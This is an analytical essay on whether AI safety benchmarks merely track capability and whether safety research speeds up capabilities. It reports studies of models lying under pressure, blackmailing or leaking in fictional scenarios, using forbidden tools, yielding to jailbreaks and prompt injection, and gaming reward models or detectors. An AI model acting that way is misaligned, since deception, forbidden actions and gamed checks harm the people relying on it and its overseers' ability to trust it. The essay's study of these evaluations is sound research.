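Suppose a team trains its model on corrections to a thousand popular misconceptions so that it stops repeating them. The model's TruthfulQA score goes up, but it gets no better at mathematics, planning or programming, so the capabilities externality is close to zero. The work may still have been largely redundant. Among the chat models in *Safetywashing*, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.81 with capability, so the team's next, larger model would probably have avoided most of these misconceptions without the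 extra training.

Habryka's account of ChatGPT is close to the opposite case. *Safetywashing* found that more capable chat models responded slightly less safely to plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.18), so companies could not have counted on larger chatbots to embarrass them less. But if Habryka is right that RLHF removed this commercial bottleneck, RLHF brought powerful AI weeks closer.

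The correlation measures how closely 26 different models fall along the line f(c), so it can't show a project's externality, c₁ − c₀, which is the capability that one method adds to one model. To measure the externality, someone has to test the same model before and after applying the method, as Bai and colleagues did with RLHF.

A high correlation is still a reason to suspect acceleration. If scores on a benchmark rarely rise unless capability does, a team trying to raise the score may well make its model more capable. How likely this is depends on the benchmark. It is hard to raise a model's score on GPQA's graduate-level science questions without improving its knowledge or reasoning, whereas narrow training could raise its TruthfulQA score. Yet their correlations with capability were similar, at 0.78 for GPQA and 0.81 for TruthfulQA.

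### Companies that spend on both

Even the claim that a score would improve anyway assumes that capability itself raises the score. A high correlation could also arise because some companies spend heavily on both capability and safety.

A hypothetical company A has three models with capability scores of 6, 7 and 8 and safety scores of 80, 86 and 80. Company B has less money, and its three models have capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 40, 46 and 40. Across the six models the rank correlation is 0.79, about as high as TruthfulQA's, but within each company the correlation is zero. A's models are safer because A pays for safety training. If A took the 0.79 as proof that safety improves by itself and stopped paying, its next model could be more capable and less safe.

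*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough check on real models. The five independent researchers ran two safety tests on about 40 models from 12 developers. In one, they put models in fictional situations where the models could blackmail someone or leak information. In the other, they made 50 forbidden requests using three published jailbreaks. They measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and safety for each developer with at least four models.

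| Developer | Resists jailbreaks | Avoids blackmail and leaks | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

The averages, weighted by number of models, are −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Each developer has so few models that no single row is strong evidence. Models of similar capability also behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same capability score, but they avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of their decisions, respectively.

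After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail test and more than half in the jailbreak test. They don't claim that the developer causes the difference, partly because MMLU and GPQA leave out planning and tool use. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if safety scores depended heavily on each company's training choices.

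### How much 26 models can show

With only 26 chat models, *Safetywashing* couldn't measure correlations precisely enough for its 0.40 cut-off to mean much. The usual way to work out the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r into a number z:

z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n independent models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.40 and n = 26, z is 0.42 and its standard error is 0.21. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.21, or about 0.01 to 0.83, which converts back to correlations from 0.01 to 0.68. For rank correlations the interval is slightly wider. A benchmark with a measured correlation of 0.40 might be unrelated to capability, or it might correlate with capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlated with one another.

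The same calculation for TruthfulQA gives an interval of 0.62 to 0.91, so its high correlation is unlikely to be luck. But the formula treats the models as independent, and the eight Qwen models are not. If the 26 models provide only as much information as 13 independent ones, the interval for a correlation of 0.40 widens to −0.19 to 0.78, and TruthfulQA's widens to 0.47 to 0.94. After this correction, the strong correlations in *Safetywashing* are still clearly positive, but its low and moderate correlations mostly can't be reliably told apart.

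Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models on two benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

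A low correlation can also come from a test that is too easy. When Wang and colleagues used a single well-known jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request. Because those 11 models tied, the test couldn't show whether the more capable ones among them were safer. The researchers added two more jailbreaks, after which no model had a perfect score.

Noise in the test has a similar effect. Models' scores on the blackmail test's two halves, one about blackmail and one about leaks, agreed only moderately. From this, the researchers estimated the full test's reliability at 0.70, where 1 means no random error. By a standard formula, the measured correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the reliability. Even if capability determined a model's true tendency to blackmail and leak, the measured correlation would be only about 0.84, and a true correlation of 0.50 would appear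 as 0.42.

### A correlation that fell from 0.85 to 0.16

The most striking change in Wang and colleagues' audit concerns R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. One R-Judge measure had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on the first nine models, but 0.16 on 20 models. For the first nine, the formula above would have given an interval of 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes the later result. Researchers usually test whichever models are convenient, and the formula can't correct for that.

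The measure was specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels safe. On the same 20 models, balanced accuracy and the official score, F1, still correlated strongly with MMLU, while recall correlated more weakly.

| R-Judge measure | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Labelling harmless records safe | +0.16 | +0.07 |
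| Recall | Labelling harmful records unsafe | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of the two | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| F1 (the official score) | Finding harmful records with few false alarms | +0.76 | +0.62 |

The correlation of balanced accuracy with MMLU stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever developer's models the researchers left out. So whether R-Judge "measures capability" depends on the scoring rule, even with the same models and the same answers.

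Specificity's low correlation with capability is a poor reason to prefer it. A model that labelled every record safe would have perfect specificity but be useless as a monitor. Balanced accuracy depends more on capability because telling harmful records from harmless ones takes skill. *Safetywashing* also cautions that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. For example, a test that awarded points by coin toss would have no correlation with capability.

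The official score has a different fault. It combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below that, although all five could distinguish the two kinds of record to some extent.

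### Weak models that look safe

A model can pass a safety test because it isn't able to do the harmful thing. This lowers the correlation between safety scores and capability, and may explain part of the negative correlations for jailbreaks in the 2024 data.

AgentHarm, for example, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores the same as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of Wang and colleagues' 18 models, got the best score, which may be partly because it was less able to complete the tasks.

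The same model had trouble with InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the text that its tools return. Only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. Its score is 74% if the invalid outputs count as safe and 12% if they count as successful attacks. More capable models tended to produce more valid outputs, with a correlation of 0.55, so the choice of rule also affects how strongly the benchmark appears to correlate with capability.

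Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this problem directly in *XL-SafetyBench*. They wrote jailbreaks based on local institutions and scams in ten countries and tested them on 27 smaller or national models in the local language, along with ten leading models. They counted irrelevant or incoherent replies as well as successful attacks. Attacks succeeded against the French model CroissantLLM only 8% of the time, close to the 6% for Claude Opus 4.6 across all ten countries. But CroissantLLM gave irrelevant or incoherent replies to 63% of the prompts and properly refused only 29%. For India's Param2-17B, those figures were 73% and 3%.

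Across the 27 models, attack success and failure to engage had a correlation of −0.81, partly because a reply can't belong to both categories. The correlation is still a good reason to report the two separately, which *Safetywashing* doesn't do in its jailbreak correlations.

### Honesty and accuracy

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022 that researchers separate honesty from accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a large test that does so. Several of them had also worked on *Safetywashing*.

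The MASK test first establishes what a model believes, in the limited sense of the answer it consistently gives to a factual question when nothing is at stake. The researchers ask the question three times in neutral terms, with extra checks for yes-or-no questions. They then give the model a task that gives it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. If the model contradicts its earlier answer, it has lied. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, it is inaccurate but honest.

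Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but to lie more often under pressure. Training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. None of the leading models in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

The negative correlation for honesty may exaggerate the trend. Ren and colleagues counted a model as lying only if it had a consistent belief to contradict, so a small model that answered the neutral questions inconsistently couldn't be counted as lying on that item. Training computation is also an imperfect substitute for a capabilities score, especially when models differ in their later training. Even so, only a large error could explain the gap between −0.60 and a strong positive correlation like TruthfulQA's. Honesty did not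 improve with scale in these models, even though TruthfulQA scores did.

In early tests on TruthfulQA, larger models scored worse because they had picked up more misconceptions from their training text, but even larger models later reversed the trend. Depending on which correlation a researcher used, truthfulness would have looked like a problem that scaling makes worse or one that it solves. A correlation describes the models in the sample, so using it to predict what would happen anyway means assuming that the next generation will follow the same pattern.

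### Choosing the forbidden tool

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to remove ability from the test altogether. They gave a model a workplace task and two tools for completing it. One tool was safe, and the instructions forbade the other and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model then received up to 12 messages that put it under growing pressure, for example from an approaching deadline or a senior manager. The benchmark's score is the share of scenarios in which the model eventually used the forbidden tool.

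Under full pressure, scores averaged 47% and ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They correlated at about 0.10 with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. A high score is bad, so the higher-rated models behaved very slightly worse, though 0.10 is too close to zero to mean much.

This is weaker evidence about capability than it may seem. Arena ratings measure what users like, and *Safetywashing* found that their correlation with capability was only 0.62. The ranking of models also depends on small details of the test. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool an innocent-sounding name, without changing its description or the warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 16% to 59%, while o3-mini's rose from 33% to 51%. This moved o4-mini from well below o3-mini to above it.

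Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, and the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average. The models differed widely only when they had to act. If the benchmark had consisted of that question alone, almost every model would have passed, leaving too little variation in scores to correlate with capability.

### Ten models in ten languages

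The second part of *XL-SafetyBench* tests whether models notice cultural problems. For example, a user might ask for help with a long list of arrangements that includes giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where people associate them with death. The model passes if it points out the problem. Choi and colleagues also gave ten leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 500 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in each of ten languages.

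Across the 100 combinations of model and language, MMLU accuracy had a correlation of +0.84 with cultural sensitivity and −0.47 with attack success. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlations shrank to +0.23 and −0.03. They concluded that general language ability alone doesn't explain the differences in safety.

To see what removing the averages does, suppose model X scores 92 in English and 86 in Turkish, and model Y scores 84 and 74. X is better by 8 points in English and 12 in Turkish. Its average is 89, the average for Turkish is 80 and the overall average is 84, so its adjusted score in Turkish is:

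86 − 89 − 80 + 84 = 1

Model Y's adjusted score in Turkish is −1, and the gap between the models has shrunk from 12 points to 2. The adjusted scores show only whether a model that is unusually good at Turkish, given its general level and the difficulty of Turkish, is also unusually safe in Turkish.

This adjustment removes the differences between models, but the claim that a safety score would improve anyway depends on those differences. The drop from 0.84 to 0.23 is therefore poor evidence that cultural sensitivity would fail to improve in more capable models. The adjustment does show how much of the original correlation came from differences among the ten models and ten languages. A correlation of 0.84 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.89 with 100 independent observations, but 0.45 to 0.96 with only ten.

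The jailbreak results also depend heavily on a few developers. Attacks succeeded 99% of the time against Mistral Large 3 and 92% against Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two models were also the worst at noticing cultural problems. Across all ten models, attack success and cultural sensitivity correlated at −0.74. The correlation weakened to −0.27 when Choi and colleagues left out the three models whose weights anyone can download, which are those two and Qwen's.

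### Which newer tests still track capability?

The table collects the newer correlations, with signs reversed where necessary so that a positive number always means more capable models did better on the safety test. The studies used different measures of capability, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Test | A high score means | Measure of capability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
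| MASK, accuracy | Has correct beliefs | Training computation | +0.87 |
| XL-SafetyBench, culture | Notices a local taboo | Multilingual MMLU | +0.84 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | Tells harmful records from harmless ones | MMLU | +0.71 |
| XL-SafetyBench, jailbreaks | Resists attacks in ten languages | Multilingual MMLU | +0.47 |
| Wang and colleagues, jailbreaks | Resists three published jailbreaks | MMLU and GPQA | +0.34 |
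| PropensityBench | Avoids a forbidden tool under pressure | Chatbot Arena rating | −0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues, misalignment | Avoids blackmail and leaks | MMLU and GPQA | −0.16 |
| MASK, honesty | Does not contradict its own beliefs | Training computation | −0.60 |

The 2024 pattern holds fairly well for tests of whether a model knows or notices something. In the three rows with the highest correlations, a model fails mainly because it lacks a fact or misses a detail. The cultural test requires more than stored knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 each recognised about 84% of the taboos when users asked about them directly, but only 64% and 25% when the taboo was a detail in a longer request. Noticing a taboo in a longer request is also a skill, and nothing in the request gives the model a reason to ignore it.

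In the bottom three rows, the model generally understands what it should do, but the test gives it a reason to do something else. None of these scores clearly improves with capability. This agrees with the negative correlations that *Safetywashing* found for sycophancy, and is better evidence that such problems will persist than any argument about what a smarter model would want. The correlation for blackmail and leaks is the least certain of the three. It was −0.44 on the first 21 models, +0.07 on the 19 that Wang and colleagues added in July 2026, and −0.16 on all 40 (interval −0.54 to +0.22).

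Jailbreaks fit the 2024 pattern less neatly. *Safetywashing* reported correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 for three kinds of jailbreak, while the newer figures are positive. Wang and colleagues' estimate rose from +0.08 on 21 models to +0.34 on 41, although that rise could be chance. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with *Safetywashing*, but a plausible reason for the shift from negative to positive is that some developers of highly capable models now train them hard to resist jailbreaks. If so, a critic who used the new correlations to call jailbreak research redundant would be mistaking the results of that research for something that would have happened without it.

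## Which other safety research makes models more capable?

To judge whether a line of safety research speeds up AI, we need to know what capability researchers took from it and what they would have done without it. There is written evidence of what they took from interpretability and scalable oversight. For most other lines of research, the evidence is a citation or a plausible story.

### From induction heads to Mamba

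Interpretability researchers study how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Their best-documented influence on capability research began with induction heads, which a team at Anthropic described in 2022. An induction head is a component of a transformer that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that whatever token came next then will come next again. If a novel has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway and the model has just read "Mrs", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway". The team presented indirect evidence that induction heads might account for most of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

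Transformers get this ability from attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. State space models read the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. They need less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used induction heads to find out why.

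In a toy test of the idea, the model is given a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. A small transformer always succeeded, while two earlier kinds of state space model succeeded 36% and 7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In a similar test, the model is given pairs such as a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1, followed by another "a", and has to answer 2.

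Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to pass both tests. It computes three signals from each token, called the query, key and value, and combines them like this:

output = query × long memory(short memory(key) × value)

The short memory holds the last few tokens, so it still contains the preceding "a" when the layer reads the 2. The multiplication then stores the 2 in the long memory, where it stays while the layer reads the other pairs. When "a" appears again, the query matches and the outer multiplication outputs the 2. H3 scored 100% on the marker test and 99.8% on the pairs.

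H3 also modelled real text better, although the size of the gain depends on the comparison. The table shows perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. All the models had about 125 million parameters, and an ordinary transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (an earlier design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
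| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 was 3 points better than the earlier design. When both designs included two ordinary attention layers, its lead shrank to 0.2 points, presumably because attention can do the recall that H3 was built for. In these small models, the idea from interpretability therefore helped a good deal only if the developer used no attention.

Tri Dao, one of the H3 paper's two lead authors, then worked on a successor, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which again used the induction test to diagnose what was wrong with state space models. Gu and Dao let each token affect how the model updates its summary, so that it can keep a name and drop the filler around it. Mamba passed the test on sequences of more than a million tokens, and a version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. But the induction test was one of two toy tests that Gu and Dao used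 to motivate the change. They adapted the other from a copying task published in 2016, so they might well have found the same weakness without induction heads. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits H3 with closing most of the gap to transformers but adds that Mamba replaced H3's fixed construction. Mamba mainly inherited the diagnosis and parts of the layout.

The chip company NVIDIA now uses a descendant of Mamba in its language models. The models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which use only some of their parameters for each token), with a few attention layers. NVIDIA reported that the smallest model generated text 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a comparable transformer. It kept the hybrid design in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

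*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a LessWrong post about H3, called it unlikely that this type of architecture would become state of the art. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, commented that he knew of no real capability advance from claims like those made for H3, especially none that had persisted with scaling. Mamba has since persisted, at least in hybrids. But NVIDIA chose it for its efficiency, and the work on induction heads influenced it through several groups of researchers, any of whom might have reached the same results another way. The influence of that work on H3 is well documented, but its effect on the pace of AI is probably small, and nobody has measured it.

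### Should interpretability researchers publish?

H3 was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), which describes several ways interpretability could help capability researchers. A finding might improve models directly, though they knew of no case where one had. A finding might also give someone else an idea, and the researchers behind two capability papers had confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation for their work. Good tools might also let developers see sooner whether a round of training had worked.

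Hobbhahn and Chan worry more about the future than about this record. They think a tool that explains models well enough to help with alignment will probably help capabilities in proportion. If so, the externality may be small so far only because the tools are still poor. A contributor to their post suggested that alignment might need enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand. Someone who understood language models that well could probably also design much better ones.

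They also give practical reasons for caution. Most machine-learning researchers who read a published finding will care more about performance than alignment, and nobody can take back a publication. A few findings have most of the impact, so five harmless papers are little evidence that the sixth will be harmless.

They favour publishing because they think alignment is probably too hard for small private groups. Open work, they argue, attracts newcomers and critics, and researchers take more care over results that others will check. One commenter added that so few people work on interpretability, compared with capabilities, that publishing must speed up interpretability relative to capabilities. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was concerned about direct effects like that of induction heads, but thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse the field. Stephen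 Casper, another safety researcher, pointed out that many methods that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse.

Relative numbers can also support the opposite argument. A commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that capabilities researchers will be the first to use any general insight, because their work is easier and there are more of them. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because a field's size doesn't determine how much it needs the insight. If there are many ways to make models more capable, one more may add almost nothing, whereas alignment researchers who have no workable approach could gain a great deal from their first.

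Researchers outside the safety community claim the same effects as achievements. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites H3 in reply to people who think the field has improved nothing. He also thinks interpretability has not come close to its goal of making AI safer. For instance, when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. If Potts is right on both counts, interpretability's safety benefit up to 2025 was also small, so even a small capabilities externality could have been large by comparison.

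Some developers now want to use interpretability during training. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a plan to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Goodfire researchers, the company has a proof of concept that reduces hallucinations using reinforcement learning and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. This is a more direct route to capability than an idea for a new architecture, but so far the evidence is the company's own account. It also carries a safety risk that Hobbhahn and Chan foresaw, which is that models trained against detection tools may learn to pass the tests while keeping the fault.

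### Rewarding each step

Process supervision, a method from research on scalable oversight, is based on the idea that a person who can't judge a long answer as a whole may still be able to check it one step at a time. It trains a reward model on a judgment of every step, whereas outcome supervision uses judgments of whole solutions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues compared process supervision with outcome supervision on mathematics problems. They took between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, changing only the supervision. A large reward model labeled the individual steps for process supervision. For outcome supervision, they tried both an answer key and the large model's label for the whole solution. Process supervision did significantly better than either form of outcome supervision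 at every amount of data.

The two versions of outcome supervision help to explain why. An answer key marks a solution correct even if it reaches the right number by bad reasoning, while the large model can reject such a solution. Reward models trained on the large model's judgments did better than those trained on the answer key, so these false positives mattered. Step labels did better still, presumably because they also show where a solution went wrong.

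A simplified example shows how such a reward model can raise scores without any change to the model that writes the solutions. A common rule is to multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. Suppose one five-step solution gets 0.98 for every step, and another gets 0.98 for four steps and 0.30 for the fifth:

0.98⁵ = 0.90

0.98⁴ × 0.30 = 0.28

A developer can generate many solutions and keep only the highest-scoring one. *TextualVerifier* (2025), a later paper on checking reasoning, reports that process supervision reached 78.2% on the MATH test set, which was then state of the art.

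OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* argued that process supervision is good for alignment because it directly rewards reasoning that people approve of and makes the reasoning easier to follow, while outcome supervision may reward a bad process. It also reported a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, meaning that the method it considered safer also performed better. OpenAI hoped this would lead more developers to adopt the method, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika would count the capability gain against it.

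In a LessWrong discussion of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a critic objected that the experiments were about improving capabilities and connected with safety only by analogy. That is a little too harsh, because process supervision makes a system less likely to reach right answers by reasoning its supervisors would reject, which is a small example of a real alignment problem. But the published score counts correct answers, so it would rise in the same way even if the method did nothing for safety beyond mathematics.

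*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) has the same difficulty. It trains a reward model on easier mathematics problems and uses it to choose solutions to harder ones, which it describes as an approach to "scalable alignment". The safety question is whether supervision that people can give will carry over to tasks they can't judge. But success means that the system solves more hard problems, so research like this can hardly succeed without making models more capable.

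Process supervision seems to have mattered less for later reasoning models than its 2023 results suggested it would. Developers have made much of the progress since then with reinforcement learning on checkable final answers. This is outcome supervision, which OpenAI had considered worse for alignment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains this in part by noting that a reward model that judges steps is itself learned, so models can game it in ways they can't game an answer key. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that step-level rewards make learning more efficient, but that models optimised directly against them can exploit their quirks. Researchers are still trying to combine the two kinds of reward, so process supervision may still contribute to capabilities.

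### Tests that became capability benchmarks

GPQA began as a set of questions for experiments on oversight but has since become a standard measure of capability. One version of *Safetywashing* uses it that way, as do Wang and colleagues.

Lightman and colleagues' experiments had a similar by-product, a set of 500 test problems that is now a common benchmark called MATH-500. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* shows how such a test can help a developer. To choose between two layer designs, NVIDIA trained a model with each on a trillion tokens and compared the models on knowledge, programming, mathematics and common sense. The mathematics score, an average of MATH-500 and another test, was 78.3 for the standard design and 80.2 for the new one. NVIDIA used the new design in its larger models.

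Developers use benchmarks to learn which of their experiments worked and to advertise their scores, but a benchmark doesn't make any model more capable by itself. Without MATH-500, NVIDIA would have used other mathematics problems and probably reached the same decision. The change of use is well documented for both tests, but there is no evidence that either one noticeably sped up AI. Tests of a skill that developers couldn't previously measure would be the most likely to have that effect.

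### Three parts of truthfulness

The capabilities externality of truthfulness research depends on whether the work improves accuracy, calibration or honesty. A gain in accuracy is by definition a gain in capability, so the only open questions are how large it is and whether it extends beyond one narrow topic.

Calibrating a model's confidence usually doesn't change its answers, as Hendrycks notes in a 2022 post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series. It can still make the model more useful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It reports 95% confidence on 60 answers, 57 of them correct, and about 58% confidence on the other 40, 23 of them correct. A user who looks up those 40 ends up with 97 correct answers. If the model had reported 80% confidence on every question, the user wouldn't have known which ones to check. The model's own answers are the same in both cases, so whether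 this counts as a capability gain depends on whether the definition includes usefulness.

Hendrycks expects work on honesty to have little capabilities externality, though a lie detector could uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't use in its answers, and developers could then draw on it. This concern is a conjecture with no documented case behind it. To limit the risk, he suggests studying how a model represents truth in general without extracting particular facts.

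Goodfire hopes to reduce hallucinations, which could involve any of the three. A model may hallucinate less because it has learned more facts, because it has become better at judging when it doesn't know something, or because it has stopped stating things it represents as false. A developer can tell how much of the improvement is a gain in capability only by measuring these changes separately.

### AI systems that do alignment research

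Automated alignment research could have a larger externality than any other line of research here. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published an optimistic paper on it, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An AI agent doing this work has to form hypotheses, write training code, run experiments and interpret the results. Capability researchers do the same things, often on the same models, so an agent that can do alignment research can probably do much of capability research too.

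Hendrycks saw this problem in 2022 when he proposed building AI systems that do moral philosophy. He wanted to make them superhuman at philosophy without making them better researchers in general, because he expected general research systems to have extremely high capabilities externalities. He advised applying existing capabilities to the neglected problem.

That advice distinguishes between two activities that are both called automated alignment research. Giving an existing agent a list of alignment problems adds little to general capabilities, except through what the findings reveal, while training a better research agent adds a general capability, whatever problems the team intends it to work on.

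The imbalance in staff makes the second activity harder to defend. If a company has 30 safety researchers and 300 capability researchers, a new agent that makes everyone 20% more productive adds the equivalent of 6 safety researchers and 60 capability researchers. The ratio of safety work to capability work stays the same, but both go faster, which leaves less time for everything else. The company could improve the ratio by using the agent only for safety work, but it would have to give up the added capability work.

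The agents may also be better at capability research than at safety research. A program can check many capability results, such as benchmark scores and training speed, and reinforcement learning can reward them. It is much harder to check a claim that a model has no hidden goals. Developers might therefore get good automated capability researchers before good automated safety researchers. These are only arguments so far, and nobody has yet shown how much a safety team's research agent sped up its company's capability research.

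### Are robustness and anomaly detection really different?

Hendrycks argues that researchers can easily avoid capabilities externalities in several areas, including adversarial robustness, or resistance to hostile inputs. He reports that almost no robustness method for image models improves their ordinary accuracy, and that adversarial training, which trains a model on hostile inputs, greatly reduces it. This is good evidence because it compares models with and without the method. *Safetywashing* likewise found a negative correlation between image classifiers' accuracy and their resistance to pixel-by-pixel attacks.

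He gives text as the exception. Training on automatically generated attacks does little to improve language models' general capabilities, but training on difficult human-written examples seems to help. This is not very surprising, because those examples are a lot like ordinary hard questions.

Hendrycks's main safety reason for studying robustness also points to a larger exception. He expects future AI systems to pursue goals that another model scores, and wants that scoring model to be hard to game. RLHF already works this way, and its reward models become unreliable if developers train against them for too long. A more robust reward model would let developers train for longer, which would probably make their models more capable as well as better behaved. So it is fair to say that robustness research on image classifiers has "little externality", but this is doubtful for research on scoring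 models, the application that matters most to Hendrycks.

Robustness also has commercial value. Hendrycks mentions that Tesla has used petabytes of data to make its driving system more robust without solving the problem. A solution might not improve the system's reasoning, but it could make a whole industry viable. Habryka made a similar argument about RLHF and chatbots, and it would apply to any safety method that removed the main obstacle to selling a product. Experiments on a single model's accuracy can't detect this commercial effect.

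The case for anomaly detection is stronger. Most researchers take a fixed model and look for a better way to score how unfamiliar an input is, so the model's abilities stay the same. Others change the model's internal representations, but Hendrycks says these changes don't help much with anything else. A detector could still make a product easier to sell by passing unfamiliar inputs to a person, although there is no documented case of this speeding up AI development.

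Hendrycks is similarly confident about research on Trojans, hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, because the methods are too specialised to transfer. He expects that making AI systems averse to gaining power will reduce their capability, since it limits their options. He was recommending this research when he made these judgments, and his record is not perfect. In the same post he wrote that transparency research was having no impact on capabilities research, but the H3 paper came out that December.

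The table compares these lines of research. "Citation only" and "anecdote only" mark routes for which there is nothing stronger.

| Research line | Route to capability | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: induction heads | Findings suggest new architectures | H3 experiments; Mamba's stated motivation | Strong for influence on H3, weak for the pace of AI |
| Interpretability: later hybrids | Mamba layers make large models cheaper to run | Nemotron 3 builds on Mamba-2 | Citation only for the link to induction heads |
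| Interpretability: training tools | Developers shape what a model learns | Goodfire's account of its own work | Anecdote only |
| Scalable oversight | Step-by-step rewards select better solutions | Lightman and colleagues' controlled comparison | Strong in mathematics, weak for later reasoning models |
| Evaluation | Tests help developers choose designs | New uses of GPQA and MATH-500 | Strong for the change of use, none for the pace of AI |
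| Truthfulness: accuracy | More correct answers | True by definition | Strong |
| Truthfulness: calibration | Users know which answers to check | Methods that leave answers unchanged | Good evidence of a small effect |
| Truthfulness: honesty | Lie detectors reveal unused knowledge | Hendrycks's conjecture | No documented case |
| Automated alignment research | Research agents can do capability research | Overlap in the skills required | Argument only |
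| Adversarial robustness | Developers can optimise harder against reward models | Lower accuracy in image models; limits of current reward models | Good evidence of a small effect in images, inference elsewhere |
| Anomaly detection | Products can hand over unfamiliar cases | Methods that leave the model fixed | Good evidence of a small direct effect |

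## Should research that makes models more useful count as safety research?

Two people can agree that a method makes models more capable and still disagree about whether safety researchers should work on it, as Hendrycks and Christiano did in early 2023 in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had objected to the idea that capabilities researchers are bad and alignment researchers are good. He called the two kinds of work "almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other, and he expected deep learning to solve the problems people worried about. But he also described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and wanted much more safety work.

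Christiano rejected the idea that making AI more capable makes it safer. He argued that what matters is how safe a system is at a given level of capability. Weak systems were never going to kill everyone, so reaching stronger ones sooner doesn't help. He thought smarter systems would make fewer mistakes, such as crashing a car or misreading a military crisis, but that such accidents were a small part of the danger. He agreed with Altman that a lot of safety work also makes AI more useful, and thought safety researchers should do that work anyway. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, replied that researchers should aim to avoid gains in general capabilities.

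### The case for avoidance

Hendrycks had set out his position in 2022 with Thomas Woodside and Mantas Mazeika. They thought it unwise to reduce some risks by increasing others, and they worried that a growing safety field might simply bring superintelligence closer. They also thought researchers would give up little by being careful, since by their count more than a dozen lines of research could make progress without these side effects.

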